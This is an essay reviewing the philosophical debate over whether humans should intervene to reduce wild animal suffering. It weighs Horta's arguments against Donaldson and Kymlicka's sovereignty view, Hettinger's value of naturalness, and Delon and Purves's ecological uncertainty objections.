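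The abstract of Horta's *Animal Suffering in Nature* (2017) mentions opponents who deny that animals matter, who put ecosystems or untouched wilderness first, or who think intervention cannot succeed. Palmer holds none of these views. In 2018, Horta listed her book, along with *Zoopolis*, among defences of moderate intervention. That description is partly fair, since she thinks helping is permissible and sometimes required, but it leaves out how much she and Horta disagree about duty.

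### Failed states

Donaldson and Kymlicka also think what we owe animals depends partly on our relations with them. Unlike Palmer, they believe we have duties to help wild animals in natural disasters and epidemics when we can do so without undermining the animals' way of life. They would vaccinate a population against a lethal disease, for example, but because they think wild animal communities are sovereign, they would not change food chains to prevent mass starvation, even if people could do it harmlessly by supplying food and contraceptives.

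Horta challenged this limit in the first issue of the journal *Law, Ethics and Philosophy*, in a debate that grew out of a 2012 conference in Barcelona. According to *Zoopolis*, a sovereign community must be able to meet the challenges it faces and provide a social setting in which its members can flourish. Horta argues that most wild animals meet neither condition.

Horta argues that although wild animal populations persist, most individual animals die young, and it is the individuals that matter. He compares their situation to a humanitarian catastrophe or an irretrievably failed state. Donaldson and Kymlicka think help should restore a community's ability to manage on its own, but Horta replies that there was never a good period to restore, and that the food cycles they want to leave alone kill the young.

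Horta also thinks that most animals don't form political communities, because a community needs someone who can make decisions for it. He accepts that some herds may qualify, since they have leaders who decide where to migrate or when to flee. He excludes shoals of fish that make no collective decisions. He also excludes ecosystems, because predators and their prey are no more a community than two armies at war.

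Horta then uses Donaldson and Kymlicka's own claim against them that dependence is not bad in itself for domesticated animals. If so, he says, self-rule is valuable only for what it brings, and it is worth little to animals that will die without help. He adds that invasions such as Germany's attack on Poland are wrong because the invaders exploit their victims, a reason that does not apply to intervening for the victims' benefit.

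Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, reply that Horta starts from a mistaken view of what sovereignty is for. Its purpose is to protect certain interests against invasion, colonisation and habitat destruction, and it is "not a prize" for communities that cooperate well enough. Animals on a coral reef may eat one another, but they all need the reef, so it makes sense to assign sovereignty to the whole region. Human states also contain citizens who dislike each other and share few aims.

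This is a good answer to Horta's point about political communities. A rule against bulldozing the savannah protects both lions and gazelles, whether or not they form a political community. But a rule against taking the animals' land gives us no reason to keep out people who want to feed them. Donaldson and Kymlicka recognise this and argue separately against large-scale help.

They say that food cycles do not make a wild animal community a failed state. Murder rates are almost a hundred times higher in some countries than in others, yet nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make it safer. They also cite a UN estimate that 200 million women are missing worldwide, mainly in India and China, because of practices such as infanticide and sex-selective abortion. No one proposes an invasion to end these practices, which are so embedded in daily life that outsiders could hardly change them.

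The comparison with murder is weak because nearly everyone in a country with a terrible murder rate still survives from one year to the next, whereas nearly all young cod die. The missing women are a better example, because the injustice is enormous and invasion would still be a mistake. But that is because invasion would do more harm than good, and Horta already accepts that we shouldn't intervene in such cases.

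Donaldson and Kymlicka also argue that justice has to take wild animals as they are. They think we should accept predation for the foreseeable future, just as most people accept death as a fixed part of human life. But they acknowledge that we try to prevent early deaths among humans, and most deaths in nature are early.

### The giant zoo

Donaldson and Kymlicka's strongest argument is that ending predation and food cycles would take away wild animals' freedom. People would have to turn nature into a zoo, they write, where each species had safe quarters and a secure food supply but managers controlled its movements and breeding. Horta had already objected to this comparison in a footnote. He said that zoos exploit animals for profit, whereas massive intervention would be more like a sanctuary, and that their own book, *Zoopolis*, says domesticated animals can live wonderfully in sanctuaries.

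Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that a sanctuary gives a farm animal more freedom than it had before but would give a wild animal less. Stopping predation on a reef would require putting the animals in separate compartments, and saving songbirds from falcons would require confining both. Many captive wild animals resist for years by trying to escape or attacking their keepers.

Horta pointed out that a stray dog may struggle against its rescuer and still benefit from the rescue. They reply that such force is justified because it is brief and leaves the dog free afterwards, which is not true of permanent captivity. They would even let someone distract a predator about to strike.

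The objection that helping wild animals would take away their freedom is right about predation. If the only way to protect songbirds from falcons were to cage all the birds, few people who care about animals would want it. The objection is less convincing against Horta's example of providing food and contraceptives, which would interfere with breeding but would not require cages. It also assumes that wild animals have some freedom to lose. Horta compares life in the wild to swimming among crocodiles, which we would forbid children to do however much they enjoyed it.

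Both sides made important concessions. Horta accepted that *Zoopolis* is most plausible for some K-strategists, whose lives are less bad. He also backed its practical measures for the time being, so the two sides recommend much the same help today. Donaldson and Kymlicka accepted that an interest in self-determination is easier to attribute to social K-strategists, and that many r-strategists have little chance of a free and flourishing life. But they insisted that saving the animals with no such chance would ruin the freedom of countless others that can live well in the wild.

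This leaves a conflict between animals that die almost at once and animals that survive to enjoy their freedom. Horta says we should not abandon the first group for the sake of the second group's sovereignty. Donaldson and Kymlicka do not explain why the survivors should take priority when there are so few of them. They don't need to while cages are the only alternative, but they would need to if people found a gentler way to keep more of the young alive.

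The political theorist Rainer Bauböck discusses Donaldson and Kymlicka's *Zoopolis* and their 2025 book in *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*. He says they have not changed their minds about failed states. The newer book describes forms of diplomacy between species that could lead to international treaties protecting wild animals' territory. Bauböck replies that these would still be treaties between human states, because wild animals cannot help to write international law. Such treaties could protect a reef from people, but most of the fish that hatch there would still die young.

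## Species, ecosystems and the risks of intervening

Many environmentalists would fight to protect a coral reef but object to any large-scale attempt to save the young fish that die there. They value the reef, its species and the natural processes that produced them, including starvation and predation. In 1984, the philosopher Mark Sagoff concluded that nobody could consistently be both an animal advocate and an environmentalist, because thorough concern for animals would sacrifice the wildness of natural systems. Hettinger (2018), in *Naturalness, Wild-Animal Suffering, and Palmer on Laissez-Faire*, thinks the conflict is real and gives Horta's call for intervention as one of his examples. Other critics doubt that large interventions would help the animals.

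### What intervention might destroy

To a strict ecocentrist, who values only wholes such as ecosystems, the death of a young cod is either not bad or a necessary part of something more important. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston III offers a more plausible view. Horta associates him with the idea that an ecosystem's value as a product of natural history outweighs the harm that animals suffer in it. Delon and Purves also cite him for the claim that anyone who genuinely appreciates nature must affirm predation and suffering. For example, predators helped to produce the speed that people admire in gazelles. But we can admire gazelles without approving of how they die, just as we can admire a cathedral without approving of how its builders were treated.

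Other ecocentrists also care about animals' experiences. Mikkelson (2018), in *Convergence and Divergence Between Ecocentrism and Sentientism Concerning Net Value*, values both the well-being of individuals and the diversity of species, and criticises Horta. Horta had objected to the return of wolves to Yellowstone in 1995 because more elk died, and the survivors were more stressed and ate less well. Mikkelson replies that with fewer elk, willows and aspens recovered, which benefited beavers, songbirds, fish and amphibians. He concludes that the wolves did more good than harm even if we count only what animals experience. However, more fish and amphibians are an improvement only if their lives are good. If Horta is right that animals who die soon after birth usually suffer more than they enjoy, adding more of them makes things worse.

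Hettinger defends a principle he calls Respect for an Independent Nature. He counts something as natural to the extent that humans have not influenced it. Naturalness therefore comes in degrees and can return, as it has where old mining roads in the Rocky Mountains have almost disappeared.

He argues that people already value naturalness. Visitors would stop admiring the Old Faithful geyser if they learned that park staff timed its eruptions with baking soda, and an athlete's performance impresses us less if steroids produced it. He thinks a world in which humans had planted every tree, chosen which species existed and decided when it rained would be impoverished and lonely, and that trying to create it would show a lack of humility.

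These examples show that people care about how things came to be, but not that they should accept much suffering for it. Few people would let someone drown to keep a geyser genuine. Hettinger agrees that other values can outweigh naturalness, and that wild animals' pain is bad in itself and gives us a reason to help. He thinks it may often be advisable to shoot a dying elk to end its suffering, and that it would be wrong to ignore a suffering animal when helping would not significantly reduce naturalness. This is more demanding than Palmer's view. But he holds that naturalness typically outweighs suffering for large interventions, such as eliminating predators or giving contraceptives to whole populations.

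His principle has some odd consequences, because it counts against benefiting wild animals as well as harming them. If anglers built a fish ladder that let trout reach a new lake, the principle would count in favour of removing it. If humans had introduced a painful disease into a herd, the principle would count against capturing the animals to give them a medical implant, because that would influence them further, even though they would otherwise go on suffering.

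### Horta's replies to environmentalists

Horta's 2018 paper, which appeared in the same journal issue as Hettinger's, replies to ecocentrism and naturocentrism in general. He first points out that ecocentrists don't think nature is untouchable, since they often support intervening to conserve or restore an ecosystem. This is true, but it does little to answer Hettinger. Hettinger would have supported killing the first few dozen European rabbits in Australia before they multiplied into billions, because that would have reduced human influence on the continent. Managing wild animals for their own welfare would usually increase that influence.

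Horta's better reply is that most ecocentrists don't put ecosystems first when serious human interests are at stake, and he thinks it would be speciesist to treat equally strong animal interests differently. If enough suffering can outweigh an ecosystem's value, he argues, there may well be enough suffering in nature to do so. He makes the same argument about the value of naturalness.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ecosystems always come first. It is less effective against a pluralist, who thinks many different things are valuable and accepts trade-offs between them. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, review the debate for conservationists without taking a side. They describe the pluralist's worry that managing ecosystems only for animal welfare would destroy much of their cultural, historical and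 scientific value. A pluralist can grant that some amount of suffering would outweigh this value but deny that the current amount does.

Suppose famine killed nearly all the children born in a remote valley, and draining a wetland was the only way to prevent it. Almost everyone would drain it. Horta can fairly ask why the wetland should matter more when the starving young are frogs.

Hettinger has two possible answers. He thinks the value of a living thing depends partly on its sophistication, so he could say that a tadpole's hunger matters less than a child's. This appeals to mental capacities, so it isn't speciesism in the simple sense, but he would still have to argue that similar pains differ in importance. He also observes that raising buildings above flood level reduces naturalness only a little, while steering wild animals' migrations away from floods would reduce it a lot. Protecting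 every tadpole would likewise mean managing almost every pond. This second answer is better because it doesn't require animals' pain to matter less.

Neither philosopher, though, gives a way to compare the loss of naturalness with the suffering that intervention would prevent. If nearly all the animals born in a wetland have terrible lives, its wildness would have to be extraordinarily valuable to justify leaving them alone, but Hettinger's position is much easier to accept if most of those lives are mildly good. The outweighing reply therefore depends heavily on premise 3.

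Horta also argues that in many places environmentalists have little reason to oppose intervention. Ecocentrists seldom care about the ecosystems of cities, industrial land or intensively farmed fields. He thinks naturocentrists should allow intervention even more widely, because many forests are partly the work of humans. Hettinger would accept the point about cities but not about forests. A planted forest can become more natural over time, and he thinks naturalness grows more valuable as it becomes rarer.

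Horta argues that biocentrists should strongly support intervention, because most living things die early, whether or not they are sentient. Intervention could leave fewer organisms alive, which might seem to give biocentrists a reason to oppose it too, but he says biocentrism is about what is good for living things, not how many of them there are. However, if being alive is good in itself, a seedling that lives for a week has had a week of something good, and it isn't obvious that it would have been better off never sprouting. A biocentrist could also accept a duty not to harm living things without accepting a duty to save them. Horta shows that biocentrists have some reason to prevent early deaths, but not that they should strongly support intervention.

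### Whether fewer wild animals would be better

Destroying habitat is one way to prevent net-negative lives. Horta claimed in 2013 that it does not harm animals if fewer of them come to exist. Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguished animals that never exist from animals that someone kills. The distinction matters here because clearing a forest prevents future births but also kills animals that already live there.

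Horta's 2018 paper does not call for reducing any existing habitat. It does consider several cases in which human decisions affect how many animals are born:

- **Deserts.** Planting and irrigating a natural desert increases plant growth, which could allow more animals to be born and die young. Horta opposes this, and thinks ecocentrists and naturocentrists should too.
- **Elephants.** They eat plants that would otherwise feed smaller animals with many more young. Horta thinks protecting elephants therefore seems to prevent suffering as well as helping the elephants, though he warns that other effects might change this assessment.
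- **Whales.** They also eat food that smaller animals would otherwise eat, but their faeces spread iron and other nutrients that help plankton grow. Protecting whales might therefore lead to more small animals.
- **Global warming.** Horta thinks its overall effect on animals probably depends on whether plant and plankton growth increases or decreases worldwide, which is still hard to predict.

Horta clearly counts preventing net-negative lives as a benefit. But he can support leaving a desert dry or protecting elephants without being committed to clearing a forest, since the first kills no animals and the second is good for the elephants.

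Sandler and Palmer describe an argument that would take Horta's position further. If wild animals' welfare is very poor, we can't improve it, and it takes priority over environmental values, then it seems best to have as few sentient wild animals as possible. The massive depletion of wild vertebrates over the past 50 years then looks like a good thing. They present this as an apparent *reductio ad absurdum* of the wild animal welfare view in general, not Horta's in particular.

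Horta thinks we can help wild animals, which the argument denies. He could also reply that the depletion involved killing, and that there could be fewer vertebrates without there being fewer animals overall. By his reasoning about elephants, losing large herbivores could leave more food for small animals that have many young.

But the distinction between killing and preventing births doesn't completely solve Horta's problem. Clearing a forest kills the animals in it once, but it could prevent births for as long as the land stays bare. If the proviso in premise 4 only requires us to prevent more harm than we cause, clearing the forest might satisfy it. Horta's egalitarianism doesn't rule it out either, since the animals that would otherwise be born would also be very badly off. To reject habitat destruction in principle, he needs a moral limit on killing some animals to spare others from being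 born. Otherwise he has to rely on our ignorance of the consequences. The 2018 paper does not endorse reducing habitats, but its reasoning gives a pro tanto reason to do so where the animals' lives are net-negative.

Mikkelson raises a similar difficulty for anyone who counts only sentient experience, and it arises even if wild lives are good. Monitored populations of wild vertebrates fell by an average of 58% between 1970 and 2012, while the number of humans roughly doubled. If humans have much greater well-being than most animals, adding up experiences might make this a net gain. Mikkelson takes that as a reason to value species and ecosystems too. This argument will persuade people who already think wildlife loss is a disaster, but Horta could reply that it assumes what he disputes.

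### Whether we can predict the results

Delon and Purves accept the proviso in premise 4 but doubt that large interventions can currently meet it. They cite Horta but criticize other people's proposals. Johannsen suggested editing the genes of r-strategists so that they have fewer young. McMahan and David Pearce, an advocate of using technology to abolish suffering, suggested turning predators into herbivores. Both changes could rely on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a sexually reproducing population.

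Johannsen uses the common wall lizard as an example. In one study, only 48 of 194 young lizards reached maturity. If a gene drive made lizards lay fewer eggs, fewer would die young. But Delon and Purves point out that populations of r-strategists recover from disasters because they breed in such large numbers. A population that laid fewer eggs without producing hardier lizards might die out, and its predators might starve. Johannsen suggests engineering plants for the predators to eat, but Delon and Purves reply that well-fed cats still hunt, and that the new plants could crowd out plants that other animals depend on. Scientists might be able to reverse the genetic change with a second gene drive, but that wouldn't necessarily undo the damage to the ecosystem.

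Delon and Purves base their general argument on research into resilience, the amount of disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it shifts into a different state. These shifts can be sudden, and whether one happens depends partly on the ecosystem's history. An ecosystem is more resilient when several species perform the same function, because others can take over if one declines. Changing how prey reproduce or what predators eat removes some of this protection and makes the results harder to predict. Climate change adds to the uncertainty, especially since its course depends on what people decide to do. Delon and Purves add that nobody knows whether eliminating the European wolf increased or reduced suffering overall.

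Delon and Purves conclude that large interventions are as likely to increase suffering as to reduce it. This goes too far, because not knowing the odds is different from knowing that they are even. If surplus births cause most of the suffering, reducing births has one large, foreseeable benefit, though the side effects might be bad enough to cancel it. Delon and Purves are more convincing when they say that we lack tested models that could tell us.

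Uncertainty also affects conservation and the decision to leave nature alone. Delon and Purves admit that we can't know whether moving pikas, small mammals threatened by warming, to a cooler habitat would turn out better than leaving them where they are. They think other considerations can settle such cases. One is the difference between causing harm by intervening and allowing it by staying out. Another is that a conservation project may be worthwhile because it protects a species or makes an ecosystem healthier. Their case against intervention therefore relies on uncertainty, on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and partly on the environmental values that Horta thinks suffering can outweigh.

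### Small measures and large ones

In *Reducing Wild Animal Suffering Effectively*, Horta and Dayron Teran reply to the objection that helping wild animals is impracticable. They point to the measures they prioritise, such as vaccination, and say that some other uncontroversial measures may also reduce total suffering across an ecosystem. According to Animal Ethics' *A new academic paper responds to objections against helping wild animals* (2023), they think the objection is not a serious challenge because these options already exist. They also use a survey to identify which kinds of help scientists are likely to support.

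Animal Ethics' *Surveying attitudes toward helping wild animals among scientists and students* (2020) describes that survey, which Horta helped to run. The team emailed 3,905 scholars in biology, ecology, veterinary science and related fields, and 111 (2.8%) completed the questionnaire. The team also surveyed 226 students, whom it found through volunteers at universities.

Participants considered three imaginary research projects. One would develop a vaccine for a painful disease in a wild population, another would study how to reduce harm to animals in cities, and the third how to help animals survive extreme weather. Participants rated whether each project would produce useful knowledge and whether others in their field would support it. Support ranged from over 60% to over 90%, depending on the question, and was usually highest for the project in cities. Participants foresaw mainly practical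 obstacles, especially a lack of funding.

These results provide little evidence about whether intervention works. Animal Ethics acknowledges that scientists who sympathised with the cause were probably more likely to reply. It tried to correct for this by asking about colleagues' attitudes, but sympathetic people may overestimate how many colleagues agree with them. More importantly, a scientist can think a vaccine study would be useful without believing the vaccine would reduce suffering across an ecosystem. Animal Ethics found that some participants confused the research with the intervention itself.

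Even if these measures succeeded completely, they would not answer Delon and Purves, who already accept small interventions but say that they barely affect the total. Their success would still support premise 4 by showing that we can sometimes satisfy the proviso. Horta has a good reply to anyone who says that nothing can be done, but not to someone who says that we don't know how to prevent most young r-strategists from dying. Small measures can also have side effects; a vaccine that saves foxes, for example, may be bad for the mice they eat.

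Small projects might still teach us how to carry out larger ones. Delon and Purves themselves recommend starting with limited experiments, measuring the results and adjusting, but they question how much this can achieve. An experiment on rodents on an isolated mountain is relatively safe because its effects can't easily spread, but that isolation also makes it a poor guide to what would happen in a connected landscape. Faria, an ally of Horta's, replies in *Animal Ethics in the Wild* (2022) that feasibility partly depends on whether we try, so we should develop welfare biology instead of treating present limits as permanent. This is a good reason to do the research, though the research may not succeed.

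*Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable*, published in January 2026, argues that research for the distant future is not enough, because animals are suffering now. Faunalytics' summary of the paper, *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, explains that rescue isn't enough either, because if we save deer from starving one winter, more of them will compete for the same food the next. The paper proposes estimating an intervention's expected benefit to animals and then making two deductions. One is for disturbing the ecosystem, which tends to favour animals that breed fast and die young. The other is for irreversible changes, such as extinctions, because we may need the lost species to create better ecosystems later.

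This approach favours vaccinating animals against severe diseases such as mange, and removing parasites whose ecological role other species could fill. It also favours working in cities and on farmland, where results are easier to predict, and trying riskier measures on islands or in fenced reserves. Katz (2025) argues similarly in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management* that the suffering is severe enough to make action urgent, but that the danger of irreversible change calls for caution.

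The deduction for irreversible change also gives people who think most wild lives are bad a reason not to welcome the collapse of wildlife, which could destroy species that would be useful in a less harsh ecosystem. But the paper does not provide the data needed to calculate either deduction. A rough estimate may be enough for a mange vaccine, but a gene drive that reduces the number of eggs lizards lay would require the kind of ecological forecast that Delon and Purves say nobody can yet make.
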